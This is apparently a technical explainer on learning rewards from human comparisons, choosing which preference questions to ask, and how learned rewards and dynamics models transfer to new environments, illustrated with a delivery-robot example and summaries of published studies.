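If a person prefers B to A 88% of the time, the delivery robot with α = 1 should be about 7.4 times as likely to choose B as A. Comparisons with plan C complete the policy, which chooses B 86.7% of the time, A 11.7% and C 1.6%. The undetermined constant is no longer a problem because the probabilities must add up to 1.

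The learner doesn't need to run a planner or model the dynamics, since the person has already considered the consequences of each action. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons from someone who follows the regret model, the method finds the optimal policy. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, and some favour actions that never appear in the data. The researchers therefore give rejected segments less weight in the loss, which favours policies that stay closer to the recorded actions.

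Their main experiments used six simulated robot manipulation tasks. The regret labels came from a model that had already learned to solve the tasks, so the experiments tested whether the method works when the labels do reflect regret. When the robot could observe the state directly and each segment appeared in only one comparison, the method outperformed the alternatives on five of the six tasks. With camera images, it trained 1.6 times as fast as a method that first learns a reward, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

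They also ran a smaller test with 100 or 500 human comparisons for each of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Contrastive preference learning | Learned reward, then reinforcement learning | The same with a transformer reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert data | 109.2 ± 0.2 | 99.9 ± 6.2 | 110.2 ± 0.8 |
| Walker, replay data | 48.3 ± 3.7 | 71.6 ± 5.9 | 76.6 ± 3.2 |
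| Hopper, expert data | 109.1 ± 0.7 | 88.6 ± 3.6 | 86.7 ± 6.8 |
| Hopper, replay data | 72.4 ± 3.1 | 60.2 ± 20.6 | 78.9 ± 10.3 |

The new method was far ahead on one dataset and far behind on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker replay answers don't follow the regret model, because a single person gave them all, following rules set in advance. The results are too mixed to show that regret is the better model of human answers in these tasks.

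### Teaching people to judge by regret

Engineers could also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing so in the delivery game. They showed people each segment's regret or partial return, trained people to work out one of these quantities, or changed only the question. In the last case, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgments of regret and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgments of partial return.

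| Intervention | Target | People (intervention / control) | Answers moved towards the target? | Near-optimal policies more often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
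| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |

The robot's engineers couldn't use the first intervention, because displaying a segment's true regret requires knowing the true reward. Training is more practical, but the regret training didn't carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that calculating regret and then learning new rules tired people out. They also note that the control group already answered largely by regret, which left less room for improvement. The last column's policy judgments come from comparing performance curves, not from significance tests, and most groups had only 9 or 10 people.

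In another version of the game, where the van could enter tunnels that took it to random places, asking about decision-making had no significant effect. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers significantly towards regret, although the researchers had designed it to encourage judgments about expected outcomes. Wording can therefore affect answers in ways that engineers don't intend.

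### Asking for the size of the regret

All these human studies recorded comparisons. Even the people who learned to calculate regret only had to say which segment they preferred. The evidence therefore supports regret as a model of how people compare behaviour, at least in simple games, but it doesn't show whether people can say how large the regret is.

An accurate regret rating would give the engineers more information than a comparison of two plans. Suppose the person watches plan A and says that it was 2 minutes worse than it could have been. Among the robot's three plans, only a penalty of 2 minutes per close pass gives A a regret of exactly 2 minutes, so this one rating would reveal the true weights. Saying that B is better than A would show only that the penalty is above 4/3 minutes. A month of accurate ratings would also give the engineers the average regret of the robot's actual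 decisions, which is missing from their log.

But the person has to know what the robot could have done. If they don't know about plan B, they compare A only with C and conclude that A was the best choice. The engineers would take the rating of 0 to mean that a close pass is no worse than losing 4/3 minutes, and keep using A. *SP3O* (2026) raises the related objection that the regret model assumes knowledge of the transition dynamics. The paper proposes a model between regret and partial return that may require less of this knowledge.

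People can also overestimate what is possible. Suppose the person imagines a robot that saves 10 minutes without passing close to anyone, which isn't possible in this building. They rate plan B as 6 minutes worse than it could have been, although it is the best plan available. If the engineers assume that close passes can't be good, the only penalty that fits this rating is 12 minutes, so the robot goes back to the old routine and loses 4 minutes a day. The same person would rate plan A as 8 minutes worse than it could have been. The difference between the two ratings is still the correct 2 minutes, because both compare a plan with the same impossible one.

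## Which questions should be asked if only decisions matter?

Answering questions takes people's time, so the robot's engineers should ask the ones whose answers would improve its plan the most. If they can list the rewards they consider possible and say how likely each one is, they can estimate this improvement without knowing the true reward, by averaging it over the list and weighting each reward by its probability.

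### Regret averaged over a belief

Such a list, with its probabilities, is a belief. Suppose the engineers think a close pass is equally likely to be as bad as losing 1 minute or 3 minutes. At a penalty of 1, plan A scores 6 and plan B scores 5, so B has a regret of 1. At a penalty of 3, B scores 3 and A scores −2, so B has no regret. B's expected regret is the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5. A's is 2.5 and C's is 4.5, so the robot should follow B.

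In general, for a plan x and a belief that gives reward r the probability b(r),

expected regret of x = Σ b(r) · [max over x′ of J_r(x′) − J_r(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible rewards and J_r(x) is the return of x under r. The engineers can compute this because every term comes from their belief. If they put all the probability on one reward, the formula gives the self-scored regret, which is zero for an exact planner. It can be positive only if they admit that they may be wrong.

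The plan with the lowest expected regret is also the plan with the highest expected return, because the best possible return under each reward does not depend on which plan the robot follows. With a linear reward, an ordinary planner can find this plan by using the average weights. The average penalty here is 2, so B has the highest score, 4.

If the engineers serve many people, and their probabilities match how common each penalty is among those people, the expected regret equals the average true regret. One person's true regret can still be far from the expected regret.

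### What an answer is worth

An answer changes the belief, and the new belief may favour a different plan. The value of a question is how much the expected return rises if the engineers can choose the plan after hearing the answer:

value = Σ P(a) · [max over x of E(J(x) | a)] − max over x of E(J(x))

The sum runs over the possible answers a, and E is the average under the belief. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used this value to choose questions and stopped asking when the expected regret fell below a threshold.

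Suppose the engineers ask, "Would you accept one more close pass to save 2 minutes?" Someone with a penalty of 1 says yes, so the robot follows A for a return of 6. Someone with a penalty of 3 says no, so it follows B for a return of 3. The average return is 4.5, compared with 4 without the question, so the answer is worth 0.5. No question could be worth more, because B's expected regret without a question was 0.5.

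Now suppose the penalty is equally likely to be 3 or 5. Asking whether one close pass is acceptable to save 4 minutes would reveal which it is, but plan B is best either way, so the answer would not improve the decision. Both questions remove one bit of uncertainty, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. Engineers who only wanted to know the weights would find them equally useful.

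Boutilier argued in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that a system can safely ignore preference information when the benefit is smaller than the effort of obtaining it. If the robot runs every day, an answer worth half a minute a day soon makes up for the minute someone spends giving it.

Unreliable answers are worth less. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person with a penalty of 1 picks A over B only 73% of the time. The value of asking which they prefer then falls from 0.5 to 0.35.

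Judging each question separately can also miss useful combinations. Suppose a shortcut through two private offices would save the robot 10 minutes. Each occupant is equally likely not to mind or to mind as much as losing 24 minutes. If the engineers learn that one occupant doesn't mind, the other's objection still averages 12 minutes, so the robot shouldn't take the shortcut. Asking only one occupant is therefore worth nothing, but asking both is worth 2.5 minutes on average, because there is a 1 in 4 chance that neither minds. Chajewska and colleagues still evaluate one question at a time, because considering all future combinations is intractable.

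### Where to put the question

Chajewska and colleagues also studied yes-or-no questions about whether an unknown quantity is above some level. They proved that when the unknown quantities are independent, the most valuable level to ask about is always one at which two plans are equally good.

In the robot example, suppose the penalty could be anything from 0 to 7, with every value equally likely. Plan B then has the highest expected return, at 2.5. Asking whether the penalty is below 3.5 halves the range, but B remains the best choice after either answer. Plans A and B are equally good at a penalty of 4/3, so asking whether the penalty is below 4/3 can change the decision. There is a 19% chance that it is, and the robot would then gain an average of 2 by switching to A, so asking raises the expected return by 0.38.

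B and C are equally good at a penalty of 6. If the engineers ask about both 4/3 and 6, they remove all the expected regret, although the penalty may still lie anywhere between those two levels.

### Questions about prenatal tests

Chajewska and colleagues applied their method to pregnant women deciding whether to have a test for chromosomal abnormalities. Both available tests raise the risk of miscarriage. The riskier one is more accurate and can take place earlier. Clinicians often recommended testing to every woman over 35, but the best choice depends on how a woman feels about outcomes such as a miscarriage or having a child with Down's syndrome.

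The model had 108 outcomes. In each question, the woman chose between a given outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes at stated odds. Interviewers normally repeat such a question with different odds until the woman is indifferent, then move on to the next outcome. Chajewska and colleagues instead chose both the outcome and the odds for each question according to the value of the answer.

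They had records of how 51 women valued the outcomes. They fitted a belief to four-fifths of these records and tested the method on the rest, repeating this for each fifth. The scale runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and the ranges cover different ages of the mother.

| Stopping threshold | Average number of questions | Average true loss | Largest true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
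| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The expected loss was usually higher than the true loss, so the method tended to ask too many questions rather than too few. That is encouraging, because the women in each test group had not contributed to the belief. But the "true" loss was based on the values each woman had stated in an earlier study, and Chajewska and colleagues note that different interview techniques produce very different values for the same person.

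### The best pair to offer

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed that under very general assumptions, the best set of options to offer someone who will choose one of them is also the best set to ask about. Under those assumptions, engineers do not have to choose between offering people good plans and asking them informative questions.

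If the penalty is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7, a person who can choose between A and B gets an average return of 2.9, compared with 2.6 for B and C and 1.8 for A and C. So A and B are the best pair to offer, and they are also the most valuable pair to ask the person to compare.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) gave the full proofs in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*. The result is exact when people always pick their favourite, and it still holds if they pick each of the other options with a small fixed probability, provided that smaller sets are also allowed. If their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best set to offer is only close to the best question. When answers are reliable, engineers therefore gain nothing by asking about imaginary plans.

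### Minimizing the largest possible regret

Good probabilities can be hard to obtain. Minimax regret doesn't require them, because it ranks plans by their largest possible regret across the rewards that are still possible. If the penalty is between 0 and 7, plan A could have a regret of up to 18, plan B up to 4 and plan C up to 10, so B is the best single plan by this criterion.

The engineers can also use the worst case to choose their questions. B's regret of 4 occurs when the penalty is 0 and A is the best plan, so they ask the person to compare B with A. If the person prefers B, the penalty is at least 4/3, and B's largest possible regret falls to 1, which occurs when the penalty is 7 and C is best. If the person also prefers B to C, the largest possible regret is zero. Viappiani and Boutilier call this the current-solution strategy.

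Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended minimax regret to MDPs. They describe the "observability" of reward as a "convenient fiction" in much of reinforcement learning. In their setting, people give only upper and lower bounds on the reward for each state and action. In terms of occupancy measures, the problem is to find

min over y of [max over r and y′ of (r·y′ − r·y)]

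where y belongs to the robot's policy, y′ to a rival policy, and r is any reward within the bounds. The algorithm starts with a short list of rewards and rival policies and finds the best policy against that list. It then finds the reward and rival that would make this policy look worst, adds them to the list and repeats until no worse case remains. Finding the worst case exactly is slow for all but small MDPs, but a faster approximation had an average error well under 10% in their tests.

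In each question, Regan and Boutilier ask whether the reward for one state-action pair is above the midpoint of its current range. To choose the pair, they multiply the width of each pair's range by how often the robot's policy, or the worst-case rival policy, visits that pair, and pick the one with the largest result. If neither policy ever visits a pair, its reward can't affect the current worst case, so they don't ask about it.

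On 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, this rule reached zero minimax regret after fewer than 100 questions on average, with 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards still unresolved. A simpler rule, which always halves the widest range, reduced the uncertainty to 15.6% but lowered the regret more slowly. A second problem, dividing computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the combinations.

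The true regret often reaches zero before the engineers can prove it. Viappiani and Boutilier simulated people choosing among 187 rental homes, with three homes in each question. The recommended home had no true regret after about 25 questions, but the minimax regret took about 35 to reach zero. Asking instead about the three homes with the lowest individual worst-case regret took about 50 questions.

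Minimizing the largest regret can be too cautious when some rewards are much more likely than others. If the penalty is 1 with 90% probability and 3 otherwise, plan A has the lower expected regret, but B still has the smaller maximum regret. A single wrong answer can also rule out the true penalty. If someone whose penalty is 1 said by mistake that they prefer B to A, the engineers would exclude every penalty below 4/3, and the robot would never switch to A.

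### Comparing plans that could be badly wrong

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) look for two possible rewards that lead to very different decisions. They take the best plan for each reward and measure how bad it would be under the other. They add the two regrets, multiply the sum by the probabilities of both rewards, and ask the person to compare the two plans for which the result is largest. They measure regret as a ratio of costs in one task and as a relative loss of reward in the others, but the same idea applies when regret is a difference, as in the robot example. Any two penalties between 4/3 and 6 lead to plan B, so their regret is zero and the engineers never ask a question to separate them.

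Wilde and colleagues compared their rule with one that chooses the questions most informative about the weights. Simulated people answered ten questions in each of 200 runs per task.

In a driving task with four features, the two rules led to equally good behaviour, although the information rule learned more accurate weights. With more features, the regret rule did better. Its typical run was close to the best behaviour after eight questions, while the information rule made little progress after the sixth.

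The difference was largest for a mobile robot that had to learn how its user felt about traffic through 18 areas. With the regret rule, nearly all runs found the best path after five questions. With the information rule, the average path was still about 15% worse than the best one after eight questions. The regret rule led to better decisions even though its estimates of the weights were as inaccurate as the information rule's.

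The questions were also easier to answer in the driving tasks, because the two options differed more in cost. In the simpler driving task, the simulated person's average probability of answering correctly was 94%, compared with 84% under the information rule. But Wilde and colleagues had no human participants, and they say the method still needs a user study.

The pair with the largest regret isn't always the most useful pair to ask about. If the robot's penalty is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7, the largest combined regret comes from penalties of 0 and 7, so the engineers would compare A with C. The answer would show only whether the penalty is below 2.5, which is worth 0.09, while comparing A with B is worth 0.38.

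### Information about the decision

Engineers can also keep measuring information, but only information that bears on the decision. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) favours questions that are informative about the difference in return between policies that might be best. If every plan makes the same amount of noise, the weight on noise doesn't affect these differences, so there is no reason to ask about it.

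Another approach treats rewards as the same if they lead to the same behaviour. In earlier work, Wilde and colleagues grouped reward weights with the same best path and asked the questions that would eliminate the most groups. They found that progress can be slow when every available question eliminates only a few groups. In 2024, Ellis and colleagues proposed a more general version in which the designer chooses what makes two rewards equivalent.

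For the robot, with every penalty from 0 to 7 equally likely, the measures rank four questions differently.

| Question | Bits about the penalty | Bits about which plan is best | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the penalty below 3.5? | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Do you prefer A or C? | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Do you prefer A or B? | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Do you prefer B or C? | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.07 |

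The most valuable question is the one that gives the most information about the best plan. Asking the question that is most informative about the penalty has no value. But information about the best plan is only a rough guide to a question's value. Comparing B with C is nearly as informative about the best plan as comparing A with B, but it is less than a fifth as valuable, because following B when C is best loses at most 1 minute.

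Focusing on differences in return wouldn't help in this small example. The difference between A and B is 4 minus three times the penalty, so learning about the difference is the same as learning about the penalty, and the most informative question is again the worthless one. The approach is more useful when a reward has many weights and only some of them affect the choice.

### Asking about what the robot does now

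A simpler approach is to ask about the behaviour that the current reward produces. For example, the neural network overrated the rare plan through the staff kitchen, so the robot follows that plan. If the engineers ask people to compare it with plan B, they find the error at once, because people prefer B 98% of the time. After the engineers lower the kitchen plan's score, the robot switches to B.

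Such comparisons can also measure the regret. Suppose the robot follows A, and people prefer B in 88 of 100 comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in true reward is log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, with a standard error of about 0.3. This is the robot's true regret if B is the best plan, and otherwise the regret is larger. The engineers have to trust the Bradley–Terry model and know how its units relate to minutes. They also have to compare A with a good alternative, which the current-solution strategy finds by choosing the plan that would make A look worst.

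If the engineers keep collecting comparisons as the reward changes, the reward also determines what they ask about. PARL, a framework by Chakraborty and colleagues, treats this as a problem with two levels. The inner level finds the best policy π(r̂) for the learned reward r̂. The outer level chooses r̂ to minimize

the average over pairs of behaviours from π(r̂) of [the loss of r̂ in predicting which one people prefer]

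Changing r̂ affects this average by changing both the predictions and the pairs, so the gradient includes the derivative through the planner.

This connects the reward to the decisions it produces, but the outer loss still measures prediction. Suppose the robot picks each plan with a probability proportional to exp(score), and people compare two of its picks. With the true weights (1, −2), the average loss is 0.61 and the average true reward is 3.7. Halving the weights lowers the loss to 0.53 but also lowers the true reward to 3.2. The loss falls because the two picks are less often the same plan, and nobody can predict which of two identical plans a person will choose.

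In this example, the engineers can solve the problem by leaving out identical pairs. The loss is then 0.33 for the true weights and 0.37 for the halved ones. They would also avoid the problem if they ignored the reward's effect on the pairs during training, because the true weights have the lowest expected loss on any fixed set of pairs.

### A belief that leaves out the truth

The main objection to choosing questions by expected regret is that the belief may be wrong. Suppose the engineers are certain that the penalty is either 3 or 5. Plan B is best in both cases, so its expected regret is zero, no question has any value, and the method stops before asking anything. But if the true penalty is 1, the real regret is 1 minute every day, and the engineers would never find out. Minimax regret has the same weakness, since it is also zero for penalties between 3 and 5.

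More answers wouldn't necessarily help. If the person keeps saying they prefer A to B, the engineers will become more confident that the penalty is 3 rather than 5, but any penalty that starts with a probability of zero will still have a probability of zero.

A wider belief solves this particular problem. If the engineers give a penalty of 1 a 10% probability and divide the rest equally between 3 and 5, plan B's expected regret is 0.1, and asking for a comparison of A and B is worth about 0.06 with Bradley–Terry answers. A single answer in favour of A would raise the probability of 1, the true penalty, from 10% to 96%. If the engineers had given a penalty of 1 only a 1% probability, the question would be worth less than 0.01, and they might decide not to ask it.

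Engineers can also base the belief on other people, as Chajewska and colleagues did, though this works only if the new person resembles them.

Another safeguard is to hold back some answers and check whether the belief predicts them. If the penalty were 3 or 5, the person would prefer A to B less than 1% of the time, and would do so twice in a row less than once in 20,000 times. Someone with a penalty of 1 prefers A 73% of the time, so a few answers would expose the mistake. But the engineers have to choose these test questions without relying on their belief, for example at random, because it implies that the answers are worthless. The test also has to include a comparison that distinguishes the penalties. People with penalties of 1 and 3 both nearly always prefer B to C, so a belief that leaves out the true penalty could predict those answers almost perfectly.

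## Does a reward that works here work elsewhere?

Suppose the engineers have asked enough questions to settle on plan B. Any penalty between 4/3 and 6 minutes per close pass leads to that plan, so they had no reason to narrow the range further. They use the weights (1, −3), and the robot's true regret is zero.

The company then moves the robot to a second building, where it can keep to the old routine (plan C) or follow a new plan (F) that saves 8 minutes and involves 3 close passes. Under the learned weights, F is worth 8 − 9 = −1, so the robot chooses C. Under the true weights, F is worth 8 − 6 = 2, so the robot now loses 2 minutes a day.

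Even a decision loss computed with the true reward would not have revealed this problem in the first building, because the loss there is zero for every penalty between 4/3 and 6. In the second building, every penalty above 8/3 leads to the wrong plan, and these penalties make up more than two thirds of that range.

### Rewards that lead to the same decisions

Some errors in a reward, such as getting its scale wrong, are harmless everywhere. Another harmless change is potential shaping, which replaces a reward R₁ with

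R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and the potential Φ assigns any number to each state. Suppose the robot goes from a depot through a lift to an office, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 5 for the lift and 0 for the other two places. Entering the lift then earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Leaving it costs 5, but one step later, so the discounted cost is also 4.5. Along any route these extra amounts cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

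In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping and proved that it preserves the optimal policy whatever the dynamics are. They also proved that any change other than shaping and positive scaling may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the MDP. The discount factor still matters. If the engineers later plan with γ = 1, the robot gains 4.5 and loses 5 on each trip through the lift, so it has a small reason to avoid the lift.

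Other changes to the reward are harmless only while the dynamics stay the same. Suppose the van's owner has to infer the reward from a driver's choices. The bridge is blocked half the time, so a reward of 10 for a clear crossing and −10 for a blocked one averages 0. Swapping the two values also gives an average of 0. The bypass is always worth 4, so the driver takes it under either reward.

The town then repairs the bridge, which is now clear 80% of the time. The true average becomes 8 − 2 = 6, so the van should cross. The average under the reversed reward is −6, so the van stays on the bypass and loses 2 minutes a trip.

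Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this kind of change S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They prove that if a learner can't detect it, the learned reward may give an action any average value once that action's dynamics change. In the bridge example, rewards of x and −x average 0 before the repair and 0.6x after it, where x can be any number. Their proof needs a reward that depends on the next state. But a reward that depends only on the current state and action would not avoid the problem here, because it would be 0 for the bridge both before and after the repair.

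They also worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined, assuming unlimited data from a person who behaves exactly as the model says.

| What the learner observes | What it can't determine about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that doesn't change which actions are optimal |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person picks each action in each state | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
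| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials for all starting states; rewards for transitions that nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | The scale of the reward, rewards for impossible transitions and, in some environments, everything else except the order and signs of the rewards |

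As in the earlier gambling example, we can learn more from noisy comparisons than from error-free ones. The result for noisy clips relies on comparing clips of different lengths, including a single step with no step at all, because clips of equal length would leave a constant undetermined, as in the regret studies. A transition that is impossible in one building can also matter if it becomes possible in the next.

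If the robot stays in the same environment and only needs an optimal policy, most of these gaps do no harm. Skalse and colleagues name error-free comparisons as the exception.

### Dynamics that are right for some purposes

Learned dynamics have a matching weakness. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman update, a planner's basic step, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow:

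new value of s = average of [r(s, a) + γ · v(s′)]

The average is over the policy's actions and the next states. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them.

Suppose a corridor leads the robot to the lobby half the time and to the loading bay half the time. The lobby has a value of 10 and the loading bay −2, for an average of 4. A model that always predicts the mail room, which has a value of 4, gives the same update and is easier to learn. If a new reward raises the value of the loading bay to 10, the true average becomes 10, but the model still gives 4.

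The bridge and the corridor fail for the same reason. In both cases the planner uses a sum of probabilities multiplied by rewards or values, and that sum can be correct even when its individual terms are wrong. Wrong rewards can give the right sum under one set of dynamics, as can wrong dynamics under one set of values.

Grimm and colleagues show that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model remains. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the transition probabilities have 360 degrees of freedom. Matching the updates for 4 sufficiently different policies and 5 independent value functions leaves at most 200, and matching them for 10 independent ones leaves none.

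The approach helps when a model is too small to get everything right. In a gridworld with four rooms and in a simple catching game, the researchers collected data with random actions, trained models of limited size, and tested the resulting policies in the real environment. Value-equivalent models trained with the value functions of random policies led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models did in every comparison they showed, especially when the models were very restricted.

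Value-aware model learning, an earlier method by Farahmand and colleagues, is similar but trains against the worst case in a set of value functions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to recent models that generate video for robots. It argues that a model's fidelity is well defined only relative to a set of policies and value functions, so realistic video is weak evidence that a planner can rely on the model.

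### Training dynamics for a range of rewards

Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) tested how well decision-focused dynamics models work under a new reward in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*. In their simplest task, an agent moves 1.5 units per step in one direction and 5 in the other, but the model has to use a single step length for both. The training reward depends only on the first direction, so decision-focused learning gives a step length near 1.5, while an accuracy loss gives 3.25, the midpoint. When the new reward also penalizes going too far in the second direction, the decision-focused model underestimates the steps in that direction, and the agent goes too far.

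Their remedy is to choose the model with the highest average return over a range of rewards, subject to a minimum return under the original reward. The practitioner supplies several basic rewards and the range of weights to cover. In this task, the robust model did nearly as well as the best possible model with a single step length. The accurate model came second, and the ordinary decision-focused model did worst.

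They then trained simple linear models on a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, where the reward balances tumour size against drug concentration. They trained the models for one balance and tested them on others. For patients who could tolerate only 4 to 6 doses, plans from the robust model shrank the tumour's diameter by about 35%, compared with 20% for the ordinary decision-focused model. For patients who could tolerate more doses, both models' plans shrank it by about 50%. Several decision-focused models that did equally well under the training reward performed very differently under the new ones.

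The last test used records of 5,939 intensive care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The training reward covered blood pressure and kidney function, and the new rewards gave increasing weight to oxygen levels and consciousness. The estimated return of the decision-focused model dropped sharply as the reward changed. The accurate model was steadier but had low returns throughout, and the robust model did best. These returns are off-policy estimates that nobody has confirmed by treating patients.

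Sharma and colleagues could score every reward in the range because the hospital had recorded the measurements used to compute them. The delivery robot's log likewise contains minutes and close passes, so its engineers could train the dynamics model for every plausible penalty at once.

Suppose engineers train a dynamics model with a decision loss scored by the weights (1, −1), and the model wrongly predicts that plan A involves only 1 close pass. Plan A is the best plan under these weights, so the loss is zero and training doesn't correct the error. When the engineers later correct the penalty to 2 minutes, the model scores A at 8 and B at 4, so the robot still follows A. Correcting the reward doesn't help because they fitted the dynamics to the old one.

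Keeping an accuracy term in the loss is another safeguard. In *DT²*, Amad and van der Schaar (2026) train simulators both to predict what happens next and to rank a set of policies correctly under one known reward. They report that this cut decision regret by more than half but raised squared prediction error by 17%. The simulators also ranked new policies better than conventionally trained simulators did, but this doesn't show how well they would work under a new reward.

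### Choices that economists can predict

Economists have a similar problem when they use people's past choices to predict responses to a new policy. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a person or firm picks an action in each period, and the payoff includes a random shock. With a common assumption about the shocks, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as in maximum entropy IRL.

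*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) begins by counting the unknowns. With 3 actions and 10 states, there are 30 payoffs. The choice frequencies provide only 20 independent numbers, because the frequencies in each state add up to 1. This leaves 10 free numbers, one per state, just as in potential shaping.

Some predictions don't depend on these free numbers. Economists call a prediction identified if every payoff function that fits the data implies it.

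| Change | Do past choices identify the response? |
|---|---|
| Removing an option | Yes, though there are extra conditions if some states disappear with it |
| Adding a known amount to a payoff | Yes |
| Adding an option whose payoff is a weighted average of existing payoffs | Yes |
| Changing payoffs by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| Giving one group another group's payoffs | No, except in special cases |
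| Changing the dynamics | Generally no |

Plan F's minutes and close passes are a weighted average of those of plans A, B and C, with weights 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7. If the reward is linear, F's value is the same weighted average of their values. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with the true reward weights chooses A 11.7% of the time, B 86.7% and C 1.6%. Taking logarithms of the ratios between these probabilities shows that A is worth 2 more than C, and B is worth 4 more than C. F must then be worth 5/7 × 2 + 1/7 × 4 = 2 more than C, so the robot should choose F.

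The weights (1, −3) imply that this person would choose A only 0.6% of the time, so an accuracy loss on the person's choices would correct the weights. The true decision loss wouldn't, because the robot already follows the best plan in the first building. Here, as in Sharma and colleagues' simplest task, the accuracy loss prepares the model better for a change. But if the person sometimes picks A by accident, the choice frequencies give the wrong value for F.

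Kalouptsidi and colleagues also show how much the free numbers can matter in practice. They studied an earlier model of American landowners who decide each year whether to plant crops. The model assumed that some costs of switching between land uses were zero. They rejected this assumption after adding data on land resale prices, a measure of the land's long-run value. The models with and without the assumption still predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, a response that past choices identify. But when they raised the cost of replanting crops, as a fertilizer tax might, the two models predicted responses in different directions.

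Even when past choices are enough to predict how people will respond to a change, they may not be enough to determine how much better or worse off it makes them. The robot's engineers may therefore know that people would choose F without knowing whether the improvement is worth the cost of installing it.

### Demonstrations from several places

The most direct remedy is to watch the same person in more than one environment. If they choose F over C in the second building, the penalty must be below 8/3. Together with their choice of B in the first building, this limits the penalty to between 4/3 and 8/3. The engineers would have learned nothing new from a second building that offered only B and C. They should look for environments where the penalties not yet ruled out lead to different plans, just as they did when they chose questions.

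Skalse and colleagues credit Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021) with showing that behaviour in several tasks leaves less ambiguity than behaviour in one. This is because each environment leaves one free number per state, but the free numbers for both environments have to produce the same reward for every action in every state. If the dynamics differ enough, very few rewards can satisfy both. In the van example, a driver who switches to the bridge after the repair must value it at more than 4 on average. If the rewards are x and −x, 0.6x must be above 4, so x must be above 6.7, which rules out the reversed reward.

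Combining different kinds of data can also help, but Skalse and colleagues find that within a single environment, most kinds leave similar gaps in what can be learned about the reward. Comparisons and demonstrations from the first building may therefore lack the same information.

If the engineers can't collect data elsewhere, they can restrict what the reward depends on. Suppose people always steer the robot left at a junction because the office is on the left. A reward of 0 for turning left and −2 for turning right reproduces this behaviour but sends the robot the wrong way in a mirror-image building. A reward for being in the office works in both buildings. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) did this in adversarial IRL, which trains the reward together with a classifier that separates the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. They made the reward depend only on the state, so that it would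 be less tied to the training dynamics.

Their result on recovering the true reward assumes deterministic dynamics and a true reward that also depends only on the state, so it doesn't cover a bridge that is blocked at random, or a person who minds how fast the robot moves, unless the speed is part of the state.

### Distances between rewards

Engineers would like a loss that covers every building the robot might work in. When rewards are linear, the angle θ between the true and learned weights comes close. If the features of any two available options are at most a distance K apart, then for angles up to 90 degrees,

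true regret ≤ (length of the true weights) × K × sin θ

The best option can't score higher than the robot's choice under the learned weights, so the vector from the robot's choice to the best option is at least 90 degrees from those weights. That vector is then at least 90 − θ degrees from the true weights, which limits how much better the best option can be.

The learned weights (1, −3) are 8.1 degrees from the true weights (1, −2). At that angle, and with plans F and C 8.5 apart, the regret in the second building can't exceed 2.7. The actual regret is 2. The weights (1, −1) are 18.4 degrees from the true ones, so the limit on their regret is higher, but they happen to lead to the correct plan, F. The angle limits the worst regret across many buildings but doesn't predict the regret in any particular one.

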